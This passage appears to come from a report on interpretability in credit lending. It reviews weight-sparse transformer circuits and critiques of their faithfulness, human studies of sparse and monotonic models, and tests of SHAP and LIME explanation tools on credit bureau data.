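The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string, which is a piece of text inside a program. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network a switch. A node is a hidden unit, a channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list. When a switch is off, the software fixes the node at its average value, as in Zhang's tests on images, so it no longer responds to the input. This is called mean ablation. The software looks for switch settings that minimize

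error on the task + k × number of nodes switched on

where k sets the price of each extra node. Ordinary training cannot adjust a switch that is only ever on or off, because a tiny change has no effect. The software therefore trains a number between −1 and 1 for each node and turns the node on if the number is positive. To work out the adjustments, it treats the switch as if it were a smooth dial. The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

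The 16-fold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier is an average over these tasks, comparing the sparse models with ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

Gao and colleagues measure circuit size mainly by counting connections, which can make a sparse network look simpler than it is, as happened with Zhang's pruned vision models. The replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. The result on the third was weaker.

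### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. It uses one attention head, a part of an attention layer that computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each earlier token. The better an earlier token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

An early layer produces two signals from the opening quotation mark. The detector signal is positive for either kind of mark, while the type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is the same for every string, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies the type signal forward, which makes a closing mark of the same type more likely.

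The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The researchers are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning in ordinary code.

### Counting brackets

In Python, a list starts and ends with a square bracket, and a list inside another list may need two closing brackets. Another circuit determines whether the model writes one or two. It first detects every opening bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

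Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1, any other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both lists. If the list grows to 40 tokens with the same nesting, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete model, which closed long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. They also predicted from the circuit that stray opening brackets earlier in the text would raise the average. When they put some in a comment, which Python ignores, the model closed a simple list with two brackets instead of one.

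These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, because the researchers tested them on the whole model. But the circuit was harder to isolate than the one for strings. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They interpreted only three circuits this way. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

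### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so their method cannot produce an interpretable model at the frontier of AI.

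Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability. However, the researchers have not managed to keep the model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a special model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

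### Bridges to ordinary models

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" between the two. Each bridge translates the dense model's internal values at one layer into the sparse model's values, and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's own predictions in mixed runs, where one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over.

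The researchers could then change a node they understood in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. They gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark and moved the sparse model's quote-type signal towards its value for a single mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they altered a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

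The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The two tests show that the dense model contains usable information about the type of quotation mark and the end of the line, but not that it processes this information the way the sparse model does.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The circuits again looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they did not describe what the models computed.

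In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that performed a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The pruning software found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun needed about ten nodes, so a circuit for the nonsensical task was only a little harder to produce.

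Suppose, for example, that one node adds 3 to the score for "is" after a male name and another subtracts 3. In the full model they cancel out, so the name has no effect. If the software keeps the first node and switches off the second, the resulting circuit responds to the name, although the full model does not.

Drori also compared individual parts before and after pruning. In the full model, one attention head concentrated on the person's name, but in the pronoun circuit it gave every token equal weight. Another node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

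The most worrying test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people in the pruning data always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target. Many of these circuits used only the second name and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

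Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Unlike OpenAI, Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that using averages might have given circuits that were more faithful but had about 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

One commenter on the post said their team had generally found that averages gave the smaller circuits. They were surprised by this difference but called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp". Another reported similar problems with a different kind of model decomposition and proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary would look for the most damaging combination of nodes outside the circuit to switch off, instead of switching them all off. In the example above, the adversary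 could leave the second node on, and the false circuit would fail the test.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fall short of a strict standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has on ordinary text, not just its average, without affecting the result. Their bracket circuit has independent support because it predicted failures, but the other circuits need the same kind of test before anyone relies on them. The problem also extends beyond sparse models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

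### Explaining one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies single weights without choosing a task first. In it, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

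To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raised the model's loss by 4 units and restoring it in those places brought the rise down to 1, the rule recovered 75% of the effect. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it only in the remaining places recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that passed on new text. The stricter test required a reliably high average over ten further samples.

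| Model | One new sample | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models are clearly easier to explain, and the stricter test widens the relative gap. But 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had no rule that passed. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the ranking of the four models stays the same.

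These rules may not be able to express what some weights do, since a rule can use only nearby words. A rule that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, one unit in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The rules separate the weights that matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, but a reviewer would still have to find out how the model uses this information.

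### Sparse factors of an existing model

Sparse training would be less of an obstacle if developers could convert a finished model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

The product passes through intermediate units. Each unit takes input from the few inputs for which A has a nonzero weight and sends output to the few outputs for which B has one. Researchers can switch these units on and off to look for circuits, as they would in a sparse model. Exact factorizations with dense factors needed more connections to reproduce the same behaviour, so the benefit comes from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

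Yan and colleagues converted all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, to sparse form. They compared it with a model that had the same number of nonzero weights but was trained to be sparse from the start. The converted model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after further training of its nonzero weights, compared with 3.45 for the sparsely trained model. The conversion and extra training used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion needed for sparse training. The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on two of the four tasks tested. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the sparsely trained model did little or no harm to its performance, whereas removing the converted model's circuits harmed performance on all four.

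The saving is large, but both models kept about a third of the original number of weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks that keep one weight in 1,000. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices.

The extra training taught the converted GPT-2 to predict text well, not to copy the original model's answers, so an explanation of the converted model may not be true of the original. A lender could avoid this problem by using the converted model for its decisions. If it kept the original, it would have to show that the two models agree for each applicant, as with the proxy that Equifax tested.

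### Few active units instead of few weights

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited the number of active units. Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 hidden units, of which at most eight can be active for any token. They trained it on short children's stories.

To measure how understandable the units are, the researchers had a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most strongly, then use the description to predict whether the unit would be active in 20 other examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for units in the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for units in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity.

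They also looked for circuits behind single predictions. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 units were enough to keep 95% of the probability that the model gave to "eat". Removing those units cut the probability to a fifth of its original value. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 units, though one circuit failed to reach 95% even with 50. The model was already confident in all these examples. The search also set the other units to zero and chose circuits by how well they reproduced the answer, so Drori's objection may apply too.

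Because the model's units are known, it can be used to test methods for finding hidden features in dense networks. Korznikov and colleagues compared two such methods. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's output from a few features, while a transcoder learns to predict that output from the layer's input. The researchers measured how closely the features matched what the real units add to the output, where 1 means the same direction. The transcoder scored 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47. Even the transcoder recovered the units only approximately, although the conditions suited it well. A supervisor could reasonably ask whether an explanation method has passed a test with a known answer before accepting its account of a lending model.

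### From quotation marks to a decision about a person

OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), mentions AI's growing impact on decisions in science and education, but none of the experiments involved such a decision. When Gao and colleagues presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to the circuitry behind important decisions, which presumably involves far more than two units and two attention channels. The paper cautions that even on optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and people might need automated tools to understand them.

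Suppose a lender uses a sparse language model to read bank statements and recommend whether to grant a loan. The recommendation could depend on hundreds of transactions, most of which mean little alone, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. Closing a string in code is simpler, because the right way to do it depends on one earlier token and any programmer can check the answer. A unit that detects quotation marks is easy to name, but one that responds to some mixture of rent payments, overdrafts and cash withdrawals may have no name that an applicant would recognize.

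A circuit for a whole task also doesn't show which entries in an applicant's own statements led to a refusal. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that explain a behaviour across many inputs from those that explain the output for one input. OpenAI's circuits are of the first kind, so in lending they could show how the model generally handles overdrafts. To explain one refusal, the lender would have to follow that applicant's data through the circuit and divide the joint effects among the entries, which is the same problem that makes it hard to rank reason codes.

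The doubts about faithfulness matter even more because Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to be the factors actually considered. Suppose every refused applicant in the pruning data had both large debts and missed payments. The software might return a circuit that uses only the debts, even if the model relied on the missed payments, just as Drori's circuits used the wrong name. The lender would then send out a false reason backed by a convincing diagram. To guard against this, the lender could repeat the pruning from many random starting points and test every circuit on applicants who have only one of the two problems. Barez and colleagues recommend both kinds of check, for stability and for causal effect, and warn that current practice rewards explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful.

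Validators could use circuits sooner than applicants could, to get ideas for tests. If a circuit in the loan model averaged signs of financial trouble over the whole statement, as the bracket circuit averages brackets, a missed payment would count for less in a longer statement. A validator could check for this by adding harmless transactions to real statements and seeing whether the recommendations improve. This test uses the full model, so any fault it finds is real even if the circuit that suggested the test is wrong. US bank regulators leave generative models out of their model-risk guidance, so for now each bank has to decide whether to run such tests.

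## Whether people understand sparse and monotonic models better

Experiments with people only partly support the idea that sparse and monotonic models are easier to understand. People predict a model's output better when its formula is visible and has few inputs, but they are no better at noticing its mistakes. Medical experts are more willing to use rules that match known directions of effect, but this doesn't show that they understand those rules better. None of the studies described here tested rejected loan applicants, model validators or bank supervisors, and most used models much simpler than a neural network.

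People understand a model if they can predict its output, find a fault in it or work out what would change a decision. They can accept a model, in the sense of being willing to use it, simply because it matches what they already believe.

### Doctors' views of monotonic models

The oldest of these experiments concerned screening for early dementia. Patients answer questions such as what the date is, and more mistakes suggest impairment. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used the program FOCL to learn short lists of if-then rules from patient records. Some of the rules counted mistakes as signs of health. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street.

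The researchers then stopped the program from using any test that contradicted the expected direction. Accuracy hardly changed, at 90.7% with the constraint and 90.6% without it. The unconstrained lists had contained an average of 4.65 tests, 2.13 of which contradicted the expected direction.

Two neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients. They rated 16 lists of each kind, in random order.

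| | Unconstrained rules | Monotonic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. Neurologist 2 had no connection with the project, but the constraint raised Neurologist 2's ratings almost as much as Neurologist 1's. Neurologist 2's average rating was still only 2.38 out of 10, which means that Neurologist 2 would rather not use the rules.

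The ratings correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way tests (0.43 for one neurologist and 0.62 for the other) than with the total number of tests on the list (0.21 and 0.02). But all the lists were short, so length was unlikely to affect the ratings much.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second medical dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. The monotonic rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

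The 1997 experiment by Pazzani and colleagues cannot show whether monotonicity makes a model easier to understand, because it did not ask the neurologists to apply a rule or predict its result. Pazzani and colleagues describe the result as evidence about comprehensibility, but a list of four or five tests is hard to misunderstand, and the neurologists probably gave the unconstrained rules low ratings because they disagreed with them.

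Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, ran a similar test with a more modern model, XGBoost, which they used to predict whether patients would survive ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. Five clinicians filled in a survey about which way each input should move the prediction, and the researchers constrained nine inputs, including age and cancer stage. With the full training data, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77.

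Six clinicians then each compared the two models on 36 patients. For each patient, they saw one bar chart per model, showing the Shapley values of its five most important inputs, and chose the better prediction. Nobody told them how the models differed. The more the two models' explanations for a patient differed, the more clearly the clinicians preferred one model over the other.

This suggests that experts can notice the effect of a monotonicity constraint in individual cases, at least when the effect is large, because Vallon and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models whose explanations differed a lot. The choices are also preferences, so a clinician who picks the constrained model may only be agreeing with the colleagues who chose the constraints.

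### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

The largest study of sparsity, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested understanding more directly. In its four experiments, 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a much simpler model than a neural network.

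The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the prediction. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test. Any difference in people's answers on these therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. The formula with two inputs was:

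price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-input formula made the smallest errors, but those who saw the eight-input formula made larger errors than those who saw no formula.

Understanding the model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. But people who saw the two-input model's formula followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model.

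The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, while the two-input model predicted $1.19 million. People who had a model priced this apartment less accurately than people who had none, and among those with a model, people who saw a formula did worse than people who did not. The other apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, mostly because of the bathrooms. People who could see a formula could have noticed this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not see one.

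A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results. In the third, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw a formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, a message warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the disadvantage again disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the numbers in a formula probably distract people from odd features of the case they are judging.

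The two-input formula is sparse and monotonic, since more bathrooms or more space always raises the predicted price. But it adds $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, a fault that monotonicity does not prevent because it restricts only the direction of an effect, not its size. A loan officer could miss a similar fault in a credit model with five inputs that all work in the right direction. The experiments suggest two inexpensive precautions. Officers could record their own view of an application before they see the score, and the software could flag applicants with unusual combinations of characteristics.

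The two-input and eight-input models differed in more than sparsity. The eight-input model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to compensate for its correlation with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers acknowledge that participants might have found this confusing or thought it was wrong. So some of the difficulty with the longer formula may have come from the negative weight rather than the formula's length. An experiment with an eight-input monotonic model would have separated the two effects.

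### Length, repetition and new concepts

Sparsity is only one way to simplify an explanation. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several kinds of complexity, using sets of rules written by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning system. The rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

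In each task, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed responses from only 367, mainly because the rest had not answered enough practice questions correctly. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, and many rejected applicants might not be able to.

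People slowed down the most when a rule set defined a new term for a combination of facts and then used that term in later rules. Each new term added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line of rules added about one second. The effect of extra lines was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (meals and medicines). Repeating the same facts in several rules had no significant effect.

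Naming a combination of facts did not help either. People were about 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time, even though this made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan.

A lender can shorten a list of reasons by merging several inputs into one factor, as Equifax does with its groups of related inputs and FICO does with its hidden features. If the factor has an unfamiliar name, the shorter list may take longer to understand. "Late payments" probably won't cause this problem because people already know what it means, but "credit depth" might. The alien experiments used only invented material, so a lender would need to test its own wording.

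None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed fact would alter the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they usually made more mistakes. Deciding this is close to what a rejected applicant needs to do, and to the explanation that the EU's highest court suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A lender should therefore calculate and state the change that would have led to approval, even if its model is simple enough for applicants to work it out themselves.

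### Smaller is not always easier

In the position paper *Comprehensible classification models*, Freitas (2013) argues that researchers should judge classifiers by their comprehensibility as well as their accuracy. Freitas objects to using size as the only measure of comprehensibility, and recommends monotonicity constraints to make models easier to understand and accept. The survey by Du and colleagues cites this paper for both sparsity and monotonicity constraints.

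A model's size depends on how it is written down, not on what its terms mean to a reader. Suppose one credit model has a single rule, which rejects everyone whose account number ends in 7, and another has six rules about debts, income and late payments. The first is shorter and anyone can apply it, but a loan officer could explain only the second to a customer, because nobody could say why the last digit of an account number should predict default.

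Several experiments support Freitas's view of model size. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, who designed a survey on how well people comprehend decision trees, report that simple measures of complexity corresponded poorly to comprehensibility in earlier surveys. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. They also cite a credit-scoring study in which people preferred decision tables to other kinds of model and used them more accurately. A table may be easier to look things up in than a tree or a list of rules, even when it is no smaller.

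The benefit of having few inputs also depends on the task. In the apartment experiments, fewer inputs helped people predict a model's output. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell which model was more accurate and found no evidence that the number of inputs shown made a difference. A validator needs to be able to predict a model's output and also judge whether it is right.

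The evidence for the other half of Freitas's position, on monotonicity, is weaker. The studies of doctors support the claim about acceptance but did not test whether monotonicity helps people understand a model. It plausibly does, because a person who knows that another late payment can never help has fewer possibilities to consider. Monotonicity therefore probably helps only people who know that the model has it. The workers predicted an image classifier's choices better when its last layer was sparse, which offers some support for sparsity, but that test did not involve monotonicity.

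People can review a model less carefully when they find it acceptable. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia study stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, so doctors might have asked fewer questions about the model if a constraint had hidden the pattern.

### Recent studies with professionals

The study with participants closest to a bank's own staff is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto. Its 37 participants included professional fraud analysts. They completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, two about credit, deciding whether each was a risk. Some cases came with no explanation and the others with one of eight versions of Shapley values.

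The researchers measured how concentrated each explanation was on a few inputs by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the square root of the sum of their squares. A lower number means a more concentrated explanation. For example, contributions of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, while 4, 3 and 3 give about 1.7. Concentration did not reliably predict whether people found an explanation clear. None of the eight versions made the analysts' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident.

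The result shows that a supervisor should not treat a reviewer's confidence, or a short list of reasons, as evidence that the reviewer is making better decisions. It does not show that sparse models fail to help, because these were sparse explanations of ordinary models, a logistic regression and a set of decision trees.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a model whose structure people can plot. The model resembles the additive credit networks described earlier, except that the curve for one input can change with the value of another. Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, used the plots to answer five warm-up questions, and 83.2% of their answers were correct. This suggests that people can learn to read such plots after a short introduction. The study is weak evidence that these plots are easier to read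 than those of other models, because it used only one dataset and everyone saw the new model before the rival model.

A wider survey, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), reports that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. It also describes a study of 25 people, which found that people form a more accurate picture of a model when irrelevant inputs are removed, its errors are less random, and the boundary between its possible decisions is simpler. This supports using few inputs, provided the ones removed are irrelevant.

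### An experiment with applicants, validators and supervisors

A direct test would use four credit models with about the same accuracy. Two would have few inputs and two would have many, and each pair would include one monotonic model and one unconstrained model. Each participant should do a task from the relevant job.

| Participants | Task | Main result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People whom a lender recently refused | Choose which of several changes would have led to approval | Share of correct choices |
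| Bank validators | Find faults that the researchers planted in the model | Faults found, and false alarms |
| Supervisors | Decide which refusal notices give inaccurate reasons | Share of notices judged correctly |

A monotonic model cannot reward late payments, so if that were the only planted fault, the monotonic version would do better because it had no fault to find. The researchers should also plant faults that monotonicity allows, such as treating a missing value as several credit searches, or giving one input far too much weight. They could then measure separately whether the constraint prevents faults and whether it helps people find the remaining ones.

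Half the participants with a monotonic model should receive a list of which inputs can only raise its output as they increase and which can only lower it. The other half should not, to show whether any benefit comes from the constraint or from telling people about it. A control group should receive the model's decisions without explanation. All participants should rate their confidence, so that the researchers can check whether it rises even when the answers don't improve.

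The main practical obstacle is finding enough specialists. If the share of people who find a fault rose from 50% to 70%, an experiment would need about 93 people per group, or 372 for four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, by a standard calculation. Few supervisors could spare that many examiners. Having each person review several models would reduce the number needed, and several authorities could run the experiment together.

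## Explaining an unconstrained lending model afterwards

A lender can also train whichever unconstrained model predicts best and use separate software to find the reasons for each refusal. The main argument for this approach is accuracy, because a better model lets a lender approve more people who will repay and refuse more who will not. US law requires accurate reasons but does not require a simple model, and a lender can replace a poor explanation tool without retraining the model. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) adds that the move to machine learning is an opportunity to fix old problems with credit models and the rules for them.

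### A test of commercial explanation tools

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, worked with two Stanford economists to test whether such tools work. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, used US credit bureau data on about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card. Seven technology companies took part. The researchers trained four models for them to explain:

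| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |

XGBoost correctly ranks about 51 more pairs of borrowers per thousand than logistic regression, a large gain for this field. But it also had about 15 times as many inputs, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from its more flexible form.

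None of these four models had monotonicity constraints. Some of the companies also supplied their own models, including one company's XGBoost model with constraints on 187 of its 192 inputs. That company set the constraints automatically from an analysis of Shapley values, not from what the inputs mean. The credit bureau had also withheld the names of some inputs, so the company could not have judged the right direction for those from their meaning. The study reports the companies' results under code names, so readers cannot tell which model was the monotonic one. But the six company models had AUCs between 0.844 and 0.871, so the monotonic model was at worst 0.027 below the best model and still ahead of the logistic regression.

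#### Reasons for a refusal

The researchers chose 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their tools to pick four inputs as the reasons for each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. All the tools were versions of SHAP or LIME. LIME makes small changes to an applicant's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple, usually linear, formula to the results.

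Nobody knows the true reasons behind a complex model's refusals, so Blattner and Spiess tested the tools indirectly. First, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse that applicant too. Then they improved the four inputs and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The table gives averages for the two complex models.

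| Source of the four reasons | Matching applicants whom the model accepted | Change in predicted risk after the improvements | Refused applicants who then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, inputs that raised the risk most | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Four inputs chosen at random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best SHAP tools did well, while LIME was hardly better than chance. On the logistic regression, however, improving the inputs LIME picked lowered the risk by 12 points, compared with 7 for the inputs these SHAP tools picked. A validator who tests a tool only on a simple model could therefore approve one that fails on the model in use.

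Two of the SHAP tools ranked inputs by the size of their contribution, whether it raised or lowered the risk, and they did worse on the complex models. Such a ranking can list an applicant's strength as a reason for refusing the loan. If a long credit history lowers someone's risk by 8 points and late payments raise it by 5, the credit history ranks first. Equifax's monotonic network avoids this by comparing each applicant with a perfect one.

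A tool can score well on the matching test even if it picks the wrong input from a group of related ones. If people with debts in collection have usually missed payments too, matching on either will find people whom the model refuses. The second test partly addresses this problem, because the researchers also improved the inputs most closely correlated with the chosen ones. With the best SHAP tools, improving the chosen inputs always had the larger effect. Still, these tests show only that the reasons are better than some alternatives. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot confirm the tools found the most important inputs.

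#### Disagreement between tools

Any two of the best SHAP tools shared an average of 2.4 out of four reasons on the logistic regression and 1.8 on the complex models. For LIME tools, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to overlapping inputs, since one tool may pick 30-day-late mortgage payments and another 60-day-late ones.

That is only part of the explanation. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 categories, such as credit limits and severe delinquency, agreement between the best tools on the complex models rose only from 1.8 to about 2.3. It reached 3.1 when they sorted by type of loan instead, but that scheme had only four categories. A high credit card balance and a missed credit card payment would count as the same reason, although an applicant would need to respond to them differently.

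Regulation B allows various methods, so disagreement between them does not by itself break the law. But a lender with several respectable tools can choose the one whose reasons are least awkward to give, and a supervisor would have trouble proving that the lender had done so.

#### Advice and fairness

The companies also had to find changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes, which got 80% of applicants approved. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62, which got only 36% approved. The most successful method for XGBoost got 98% approved, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person.

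A lender could not list 235 changes in a letter. The figures overstate the difficulty, because paying off one credit card can change dozens of inputs at once and because some of the applicants were far from approval. Even so, a lender with hundreds of inputs will struggle to follow the suggestion of the EU's highest court and tell people what change would have altered the result.

Some tools also identified the inputs that accounted for much of the difference in outcomes between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Lenders have traditionally responded to such findings by dropping those inputs. In this study, doing so hardly narrowed the gap and made the model much less accurate. Methods that trained the model for accuracy and equality together worked better. So a correct explanation of a disparity may not show how to reduce it.

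### The economic case against requiring simple models

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that banning complex models may be a mistake even if a supervisor can never see more than a rough summary of them. In the paper's theoretical setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while a regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between groups or safer lending in a recession. The regulator can see only a linear summary of the lender's model, which consists of the coefficients from a regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs.

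The regulator has two options. It can allow only linear models with a few inputs, which it can read and control completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary has the coefficients that the regulator specifies, and the lender then does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out. Let L be the model the lender would choose freely and R the one the regulator would choose. The second option is better for the regulator if

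error of the best linear fit to (L − R) < error of the best linear fit to R

The regulator should allow complex models if its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarize than its ideal model.

One of their examples concerns home-equity lines of credit, loans secured on a house. Borrowers with one may be good risks in normal times but bad risks in a recession. Suppose both sides agree that a past default adds 10 points of risk, and that a past default together with a home-equity line adds another 6. But the lender thinks the line itself subtracts 2 points, while the regulator wants it to add 3. L − R is then −5 for everyone with a home-equity line, so a linear summary captures it perfectly. If the regulator sets the coefficient for home-equity lines to 3, the lender's best remaining model is the one the regulator wants. A rule that allowed only linear models would leave out the extra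 6 points for the combination.

A summary based on past defaults might describe the lender's model better on average, but it would miss where the two sides disagree. Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend a targeted explanation, which uses the inputs that best predict those disagreements. Most explanation tools instead select the inputs that matter most to the predictions overall.

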